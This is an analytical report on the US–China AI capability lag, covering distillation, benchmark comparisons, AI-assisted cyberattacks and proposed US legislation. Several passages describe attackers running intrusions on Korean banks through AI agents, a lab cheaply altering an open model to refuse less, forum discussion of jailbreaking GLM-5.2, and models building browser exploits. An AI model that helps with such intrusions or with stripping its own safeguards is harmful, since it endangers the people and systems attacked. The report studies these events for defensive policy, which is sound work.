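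Other differences between the tests could account for part of the gap. Testers often avoid sending private questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they run its model through another hosting company, where faulty settings can lower the score. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to developers of closed models, which would inflate the leaders' scores. All the tests that the researchers classed as reasoning were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as a weakness on private questions.

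Artificial Analysis ran into the same issue when it revised its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The new version relied more on private tests, and the gap between leaders and followers widened from 3 points to 12. This suggests that the old tests made followers look closer to the leaders than they were. The gap in capability is not necessarily four times as large, though, because a point on the new version may not represent the same amount of capability as a point on the old one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

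Developers can also choose which result to publicise. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, just above the 83.8% that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 had scored. On Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines several tests, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

All of these estimates leave out models that the leaders have built but not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, and it suggests adding two months to the American lead for this reason. That correction makes sense when comparing what the laboratories can do, but not when comparing the models available to customers.

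The followers' models are mostly cheaper to run. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from open-weight models are much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would cover one attempt with Claude or 71 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, but they do help with tasks it sometimes solves. For those tasks, a comparison at equal cost would show a shorter lag than AISI's comparison at equal tokens.

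### How one set of data can show opposite trends

Even people who agree on the data can disagree about whether a gap is closing, because the trend depends on the unit. This invented example uses the curve that Ho and colleagues used to link capability with test scores. The follower stays exactly six months behind the leader, and both improve steadily, with the odds of a correct answer rising about 7.4-fold a year. The table gives their results on one test at the start and two years later. The last two rows assume a job of 20 steps, each as hard as one test question, in which a single mistake ruins the job.

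| | Start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 50% | 98.2% |
| Follower's score | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| Difference in score | 23 points | 3 points |
| Follower's mistakes for each of the leader's | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Leader's success on 20-step jobs | almost 0% | 70% |
| Follower's success on 20-step jobs | almost 0% | 38% |

The follower is still the same number of months behind, although it has nearly caught up on test scores and fallen further behind when measured by mistakes or long jobs. The gap in scores shrinks only because the leader has run out of questions to get right, which eventually happens with every popular test. The example also shows why a follower can look strong on short tasks and much weaker on long ones, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests.

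Some published comparisons mix units. The Next Web (2026) reported, from Stanford's AI Index, that Chinese models trailed American ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023. For March 2026, it instead gave ratings from LM Arena, where people vote between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The article described this 39-point rating gap as a lead of under three percentage points.

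But Arena ratings have no natural zero, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged but cut the "percentage" lead from 2.6% to 1.6%. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but the 2023 figures measure something quite different, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much the gap has closed.

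Two Artificial Analysis indexes show different gaps between the same pair of models. On the Progress Index in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2. On the revised Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 47 and Fable 65, which puts Kimi 28% lower.

Converting scores into months avoids most of these problems, but not all. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so by that comparison the followers were more than eight months behind rather than four. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI uses a generous rule for what counts as catching up, and partly because the frontier advances unevenly.

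### How far behind China would be without American models to follow

American laboratories have far more compute than Chinese ones, so a lag of about seven months is surprisingly short. In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely.

ChinaTalk calls close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding just behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, theft, learning which methods work, and buying training material late. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The sellers often offer the same products to other customers months later for much less.

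ChinaTalk's estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. IFP, the Washington think tank, calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself put American laboratories 13 months ahead. It also estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are almost the same as the observed lag. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than distillation alone, which gives its final range.

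IFP compared the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, as in the lag formula, then a fourfold gain would cut a 16-fold disadvantage to fourfold and halve the lag.

The conversion from compute to months is the weakest step, and other writers have used very different rates. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted a lead of only three to six months from five times the compute. The table applies each rate to a 16-fold advantage, assuming that each further multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same amount of time.

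| Basis for the conversion | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 10 months |
| Lag formula, with compute growing threefold and methods sixfold a year | 11.5 months |
| IFP | 13 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 14 to 29 months |

At the bottom of this range, the shortage of compute would explain nearly all of the observed lag, and drafting would hardly be needed. At the top, drafting would save Chinese laboratories almost two years. The match between IFP's result and the observed lag is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a large error in the 13 months could cancel out an equally large error in the 6.5.

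The figures also no longer agree after ChinaTalk's own adjustment for unreleased models. If the true lead is nine months instead of seven, and drafting shortens it by at least 6.5 months, Chinese laboratories would be more than 15 months behind without drafting.

The 13-month estimate also implicitly assumes that Chinese and American laboratories have equally good methods, because IFP's calculation covers only compute. A laboratory that had to discover those methods itself, or learned them late, would be further behind than its chips alone imply. In the lag formula, learning each method six months late adds about three and a half months. So if drafting includes learning methods, as ChinaTalk says it does, 13 to 14 months is probably too low an estimate of the lag without drafting, at least if IFP's conversion is right.

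More efficient methods probably don't explain the short lag, because American firms can adopt Chinese methods too. ChinaTalk also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more of these methods.

IFP's estimate for distillation also has a narrow basis, since DeepSeek was distilling its own model, to which it had full access, into much smaller ones. A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude is trying to improve a large model using Claude's answers without the full reasoning, and it may gain much less. R1-Zero's results suggest that a large model can learn a good deal without a teacher model.

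The volume of copying has grown, however. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic's February report had given a figure of 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk notes that much of the copying concerned programming, where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Hiding a model's reasoning offers less protection there, because a customer can still see every command the model issues and test whether the resulting code works.

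Followers can also be quick without distillation. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. IFP may therefore be attributing to distillation some gains that followers make in other ways, though the total benefit of following could still be as large as ChinaTalk thinks.

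Other estimates of the lag without distillation are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington says that a gap of three to six months could almost double. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government stops distillation and closes the gaps in its chip controls. That forecast depends on chip controls as well as distillation, and Anthropic would benefit from both measures. A lag of roughly a year without distillation seems reasonable, but the evidence would also fit nine months or eighteen.

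The range of estimates may soon narrow. Tom's Hardware expects the lag, now three to six months, to grow to as many as nine now that American developers have tightened their defences and Washington has restricted rented compute. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it lacks chips. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after Anthropic described its new defences, and the model was only 64 days behind. But Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before that announcement.

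ByteDance may provide a cleaner test of how much distillation matters. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He was apparently worried about Washington's reaction, and he also argued that copying Claude could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but was unlikely to put it ahead. If ByteDance keeps up with Chinese rivals that still distil, that would suggest distillation matters less than IFP estimated. But ByteDance is much richer than most of those rivals and has plenty of its own data, so it could keep up even if distillation were essential for the others.

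## What followers use the capabilities for, and how defenders can prepare

How much a short lag matters depends on what followers do once they catch up. The best-documented uses in 2026 are in hacking, where open-weight models trail the leading models by about six to seven months. The evidence on military use is older and more limited. Most of the benefits are too ordinary to be reported as events.

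### Armed forces and state agencies

The most detailed public account of Chinese military interest in distillation is *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. It reviews dozens of openly available academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026.

Most of the examples are modest. Members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit, possibly in the Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. Researchers from the Air Force Engineering University and two other military bodies distilled several models into a stand-in for a closed one, then built tools to attack the stand-in. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank a surveillance model to run inside street cameras and pick out faces in poor light. Cheung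 also says that another institute in the group has built tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but the paper Cheung cites for this is a survey of the field.

Chinese journals usually publish one to two years after the work was done, so these papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats them as a minimum estimate of what Chinese researchers can do now. That is reasonable, but old experiments can't show how far the PLA now exceeds that minimum, or whether any of these models were used outside the laboratory.

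Some of the review's evidence is also weaker than it looks. It cites a paper as an example of a tool for hiding distillation from detectors, but the paper is about planting a secret behaviour in a model that several parties train together, which is a different problem from copying a rival's model. Cheung also seems to have mixed up three references, citing a paper on watermarks for a claim about commands hidden in pictures of tanks.

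Cheung cites no contracts or purchase records, which would be better evidence that an army wants to use a model. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China includes an annex on the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. The Commerce Department has also put Zhipu on its trade blacklist. But a company can have ties to a military force without that force using its models in operations.

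The clearest report of use in the field comes from Deepwatch, a security company. It describes break-ins at government systems, suppliers and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, along with preparations for phishing against American government bodies. Analysts attributed the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The hackers used V4 Pro, a capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for reasoning. They still relied on a leading developer's product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to run commands on computers.

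### Criminals and small groups

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into South Korean banks and other financial firms. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By mid-October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

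The American security firm CrowdStrike found files that the attacker had left on open servers. The main tool was ARTEX, a free program that searches networks for weaknesses, which a Chinese engineer had published earlier in the year. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap model, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

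CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one session the user asked for a résumé and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a city in Guangdong province. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

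Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* quotes CrowdStrike as concluding that AI tools can let one attacker like this carry out several intrusions in a short time. The case doesn't quite establish the broader claim by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. The résumé was for a security researcher, so the attacker may well have been trained. The known entry points were fairly minor systems, such as a service that loan brokers use to check on applications. Regulators also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed.

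The case also does not show that the attacker needed open weights. CrowdStrike's findings, as reported, do not establish whether the attacker ran the Chinese models privately or paid to use them online. If the attacker paid to use them online, any closed model with equally loose checks would have worked just as well.

Other evidence of criminal interest consists mostly of discussion. In June, a GuidePoint Security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

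Experiments give a better idea of what open-weight models could do for attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it, so anyone can study the fix to find the flaw while users are still exposed. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay in Firefox. The model built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The open model GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, 2026, according to a Russian news article, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. All six attacks also relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time, so they are weaker evidence than six unrelated successes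 would be. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

RAND's study of weight theft assumed an amateur had $1,000 to spend on one operation. But Epoch AI's researchers also built the environment the model worked in, and an amateur would have to do something similar.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had limited to selected companies because the model was so good at hacking. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's failure on Chrome, because an attacker who breaks the engine still has to get past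 the browser's other defences.

Anthropic also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to refuse fewer requests, and found that the copy could still do most of its normal tasks. The House committees estimated that removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to benefit if open weights are seen as dangerous, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

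### What everyone else gains

Most users want a follower's model for ordinary work, mainly because it is cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. Both attackers and companies testing their own networks can benefit from these savings.

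Poorer countries gain access to models they could not have trained. According to a count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries have public cloud regions, where companies rent out computing power, and only 30 have regions with the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without them can still download a small open-weight model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

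Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns against overstating this. A country that can run another country's model cheaply still can't train one. If it uses the model through a foreign company's service, it also sends its data abroad and depends on that company's terms.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself avoids both problems. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

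Defenders can use followers' models too. Z.ai says it worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source software, and that experts confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. The company had disclosed 53 of them when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It was keeping most of the others secret while it notified the projects. In the meantime, an attacker with the same model could search the same public code.

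### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments can't stop such capabilities from spreading for long. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

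Toner argues that a government can watch the most capable models by monitoring only a few huge data centres. Keeping one fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands gets harder, she argues, because the capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could track the uranium at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium gave inspectors something physical to control.

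Toner proposes that governments treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", the limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. The buffer starts when someone can clearly forecast a capability, and ends when the capability is widely available. If the lag is L months and tests give warning f months before a leader's model has the capability, then

buffer = L + f.

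If followers lag by six months and forecasts give three months' warning, defenders have nine months to prepare. Governments can lengthen that time by slightly delaying the spread, which Toner supports, or by forecasting better. For hacking, she suggests that governments use the time to train the operators of power grids and similar systems, pay for defensive tools that use the best models, and plan for recovery from large attacks.

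She doesn't promise this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 comes close to the second case. Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2's base model further, and in two months the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the starting point, though not Z.ai's training tasks or compute.

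*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of preparation. It describes harm as a sequence of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to act on development and spread. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the dangerous use, the initial harm and the wider effects.

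A weapons manufacturer, for example, can prepare for a phishing attack in three ways, regardless of which model the attacker uses or who released it. It can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise false emails and give very few employees access to sensitive files, which is defence. It can also put misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less, which is a remedy.

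Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt to AI as well as limit models, much as countries build flood defences as well as cut emissions. Safeguards on models can fail, and they block some good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to medical students. A society that copes better with misuse can let more people have open models with less risk.

Pilz and colleagues give similar advice, based on a model of falling costs in which the biggest spender stays ahead even as its earlier capabilities spread. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of that work by Heim and Pilz, recommends that leaders warn governments early and use their lead to build defences. A leader can build these defences with a better model than its followers have, and can run more copies of it. Toner agrees that using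 AI for defence helps to some extent, but many useful preparations have nothing to do with AI.

### The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders

Anthropic tried something close to this in 2026. On April 7 it described Mythos Preview's skills in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), and it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. The warning was justified, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, in which Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, found that the model was a major advance at building exploits.

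| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic describes Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, with open weights | 70 |
| August 14 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 and promises its weights in two weeks | 129 |
| Late September | The Korean break-ins begin | about 170 |
| October 29 | Epoch AI publishes its Firefox results | 205 |

How long defenders had before other models came close to Mythos Preview depends on the skill. On targeted tests of flaw-finding, GLM-5.2 was roughly in Mythos Preview's range ten weeks after the announcement, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. But the American government's CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model from February. On Anthropic's exploit-building test, an open-weight model came close only in August. Defenders therefore had between two and five months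 after the announcement, plus any early access Anthropic had given them.

Mozilla used that time well. It had been searching Firefox with AI since February, and an earlier Claude model had led to 22 security fixes. An early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 more in a single release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla also credits better techniques for directing the models and filtering their output.

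Mozilla thinks defenders can now win. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of skilled work looking for it, while a defender has to protect everything. If a model makes all such flaws easy to find, the developer can find them all first. Mozilla had not seen any kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not.

Epoch AI's October results weaken that view. GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw in Firefox after Mozilla had spent months searching with a stronger model. Developers add code all the time, so the flaw may have been new. If it was, Mozilla will have to keep searching for as long as it changes the browser. A single round of repairs isn't enough, but Mozilla could still have an advantage over attackers, because they have to pay for their searches too.

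Many defenders had no early access. In *Cut Off*, AI policy writer Leicht describes Anthropic's partners as a limited selection of American corporations, and OpenAI restricted its comparable GPT-5.5-cyber in the same way. Leicht warns that such restrictions could leave other countries less safe as well as poorer. The US government also temporarily restricted the Mythos models before allowing a limited return, according to an Axios report cited in eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. That may have shortened some defenders' head start.

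South Korea had warning of Mythos Preview but little access to it. By April 17 its financial sector was discussing the model, and an industry official said the country's heavy reliance on foreign software left it exposed, according to The Korea Times (2026). Regulators increased the year's surprise hacking drills from one to two and added AI attackers for the first time, as Asia Business Daily's *FSS Expands Blind Penetration Testing for Financial Sector to Twice a Year* reports. They ran the first drill in May and June, and the break-ins began about three months later.

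Early access would probably have helped the Korean banks only a little. American companies could repair browsers and operating systems that Koreans also use, but they had no reason to examine a Korean bank's loan-inquiry service. Only the bank or its suppliers could do that. The attacker also relied mainly on a cheap model, and nobody has shown that the break-ins needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview. If a weaker model was enough, the banks needed to start preparing before April.

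### Whether six months is enough

How well defenders can prepare depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn argues that, because of AI, getting fixes installed is now harder than finding flaws and writing the fixes.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer gets early access to a leader's model six months before attackers have something similar, and needs two months to find and fix the important flaws. Users then have four months to install the fixes. If half of the remaining users update in every period of h months, the share still exposed after t months is

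0.5^(t/h).

The table compares a buffer of six months with one of eight.

| Time for half the remaining users to update | Exposed after a 6-month buffer | Exposed after an 8-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| One week, as with a browser that updates itself | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Two months, as with a well-run company | 25% | 12.5% |
| One year, as with old industrial equipment | 79% | 71% |

Delaying attackers by two months makes no difference to the browser and very little to the old equipment. It helps most with systems that are repaired more slowly than the browser but faster than the old equipment, where it halves the number of exposed users. For the slowest systems, a government would do better to speed up repairs or disconnect the machines than to delay the attackers by a few weeks.

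Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a small extension of this kind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. In the invented example, two more weeks would reduce the well-run company's 25% to about 21%.

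The Firefox attacks show that attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and try to exploit it before users receive the update. A longer buffer doesn't solve this problem, because every new fix gives attackers another chance. Mozilla put out six releases in about 39 days, roughly one every eight days. A fix that entered the public code just after a release could take a week or more to reach users, while GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to exploit a flaw. Epoch AI recommends that developers shorten this delay and avoid publishing several fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws.

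Six months therefore looks long enough for a rich software company that updates its users' machines automatically and keeps looking for flaws. It is too short for many banks, hospitals and factories that have to arrange their own repairs, especially if they start only when a leader announces a new model. Some of what they need doesn't depend on the latest model. In their review, the Korean regulators found ordinary deficiencies at nearly a quarter of firms, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been urging organisations to get the basics right.

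### Where attack is easier than defence

Defence is easier in software because a developer can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even if the defender has the better model. A model might help design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

There may also be no buffer. Heim and Pilz acknowledge that some specialised models, such as those that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, may need little compute. A small group could then develop a dangerous capability before any leading firm had discovered it and warned others. If the group ran the model on its own computers, nobody could monitor it for misuse through the cloud, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

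Defenders can still act at other points in Bernardi and colleagues' chain. A person who wants to make a pathogen needs materials as well as instructions, and a company that sells made-to-order DNA can check its customers' orders. Toner's other suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

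Heim and Pilz advise governments to prepare ways, including tighter control of compute, to substantially delay the spread of capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against. Toner is more doubtful about long-term restrictions but accepts short delays. She doesn't claim that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

Defences that take longer to build depend more on early forecasts. If a country needs two years to build up its stockpiles and vaccine factories, and followers are six months behind the leaders, it has to start 18 months before any leader's model has the dangerous capability.

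## Proposals to restrict copying and the release of models

During 2026, American officials and lawmakers looked for ways to use the law to keep followers further behind the leading AI developers. Some of their proposals would punish unauthorised distillation, and others would keep Chinese models out of government systems. AI companies argued about whether anyone should be free to publish the weights of a very capable model. By early December, the government had issued plenty of warnings and advice, but Congress had enacted none of the bills in the table.

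| Measure | What it does or would do | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Promises to help American developers detect distillation | No private company | In effect since April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Names distillers of closed American models and allows sanctions against them | Foreign companies and individuals | Passed a House committee |
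| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sets voluntary standards for stopping distillation | No private company | Before a House committee |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bans Chinese models and software built on them | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers | Introduced in the House |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bans certain Chinese firms' models and models derived from them | The Defense Department | Awaiting the final text of the bill |

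### Punishing distillation

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 commits the administration to telling American developers what it knows about distillation campaigns, helping them coordinate their defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum contains no prohibitions. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

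H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised use of a closed American model to train or improve another model, if the user also gets round access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of use that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the user's purpose from the pattern of requests. For example, MiniMax's shift of nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day is the sort of evidence that would count.

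Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies would have to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which resellers had knowingly supplied the accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. Officials from several agencies would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. The version introduced in April requires the vote only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of early 2026 could lead to sanctions but wouldn't trigger the vote.

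The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 8283 and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Just Security thought lawmakers might attach the bill to the annual defence bill. But by December 3 congressional leaders had agreed to attach only three measures, all concerning chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

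The government already has much of the power in the bill but has been reluctant to use it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had "the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* (Formosa Deportiva). By mid-October, the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

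H.R. 8283 would require officials to investigate and publish names, but the decision to punish anyone would still depend on relations with China. Just Security considers that an advantage, because the president could offer to postpone or lift sanctions in return for better behaviour from Beijing. It also acknowledges that past American responses to Chinese copying have been disappointing.

An Entity List designation may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The designation makes it harder to buy American chips and software, but a company can still rent chips through others, use Huawei chips, and collect a rival's outputs through fake accounts.

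The AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced on October 22, relies on cooperation instead. NIST, the federal standards agency, would agree on a definition of distillation attacks with industry and publish voluntary advice on stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The advice could be useful even without penalties. Anthropic has asked other American providers to adopt defences like its own, because distillers will otherwise move to whichever service has the weakest defences.

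Antitrust law hinders such cooperation because competitors have to be careful about what they tell each other. In April, uncertainty about the rules was still limiting what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared about distillation, according to a Bloomberg report that Just Security cites. The Just Security article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say publicly that narrow exchanges of this kind are legal. The agencies made a similar statement about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014.

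### Whether distillation is theft

American officials often call distillation theft, but existing law gives them little support. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the possible legal claims. Copyright can protect a model's code, but a distiller never sees the code. Copyright generally doesn't protect the model's answers, because American law requires a human author. Patents don't help either, because copying answers doesn't copy a patented invention.

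A trade-secret claim is more plausible, but it requires the owner to have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and any customer can get ordinary answers from Claude or GPT. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if a distiller obtained the model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Since then, Anthropic has described extensive extraction of Claude's reasoning. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says that OpenAI has also reported an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. The trade-secret argument therefore looks stronger than it did in July, although no court has tested it on these facts.

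Distillers often break the terms of use, but those terms bind only the people who agree to them. A laboratory that buys Claude's answers from a reseller may have no contract with Anthropic. The same is true of a start-up that trains on Kimi's outputs, even if Kimi was trained on Claude's. When a customer breaks the terms, Anthropic would normally have to sue for damages, which is hard if the customer used a false name and is in China.

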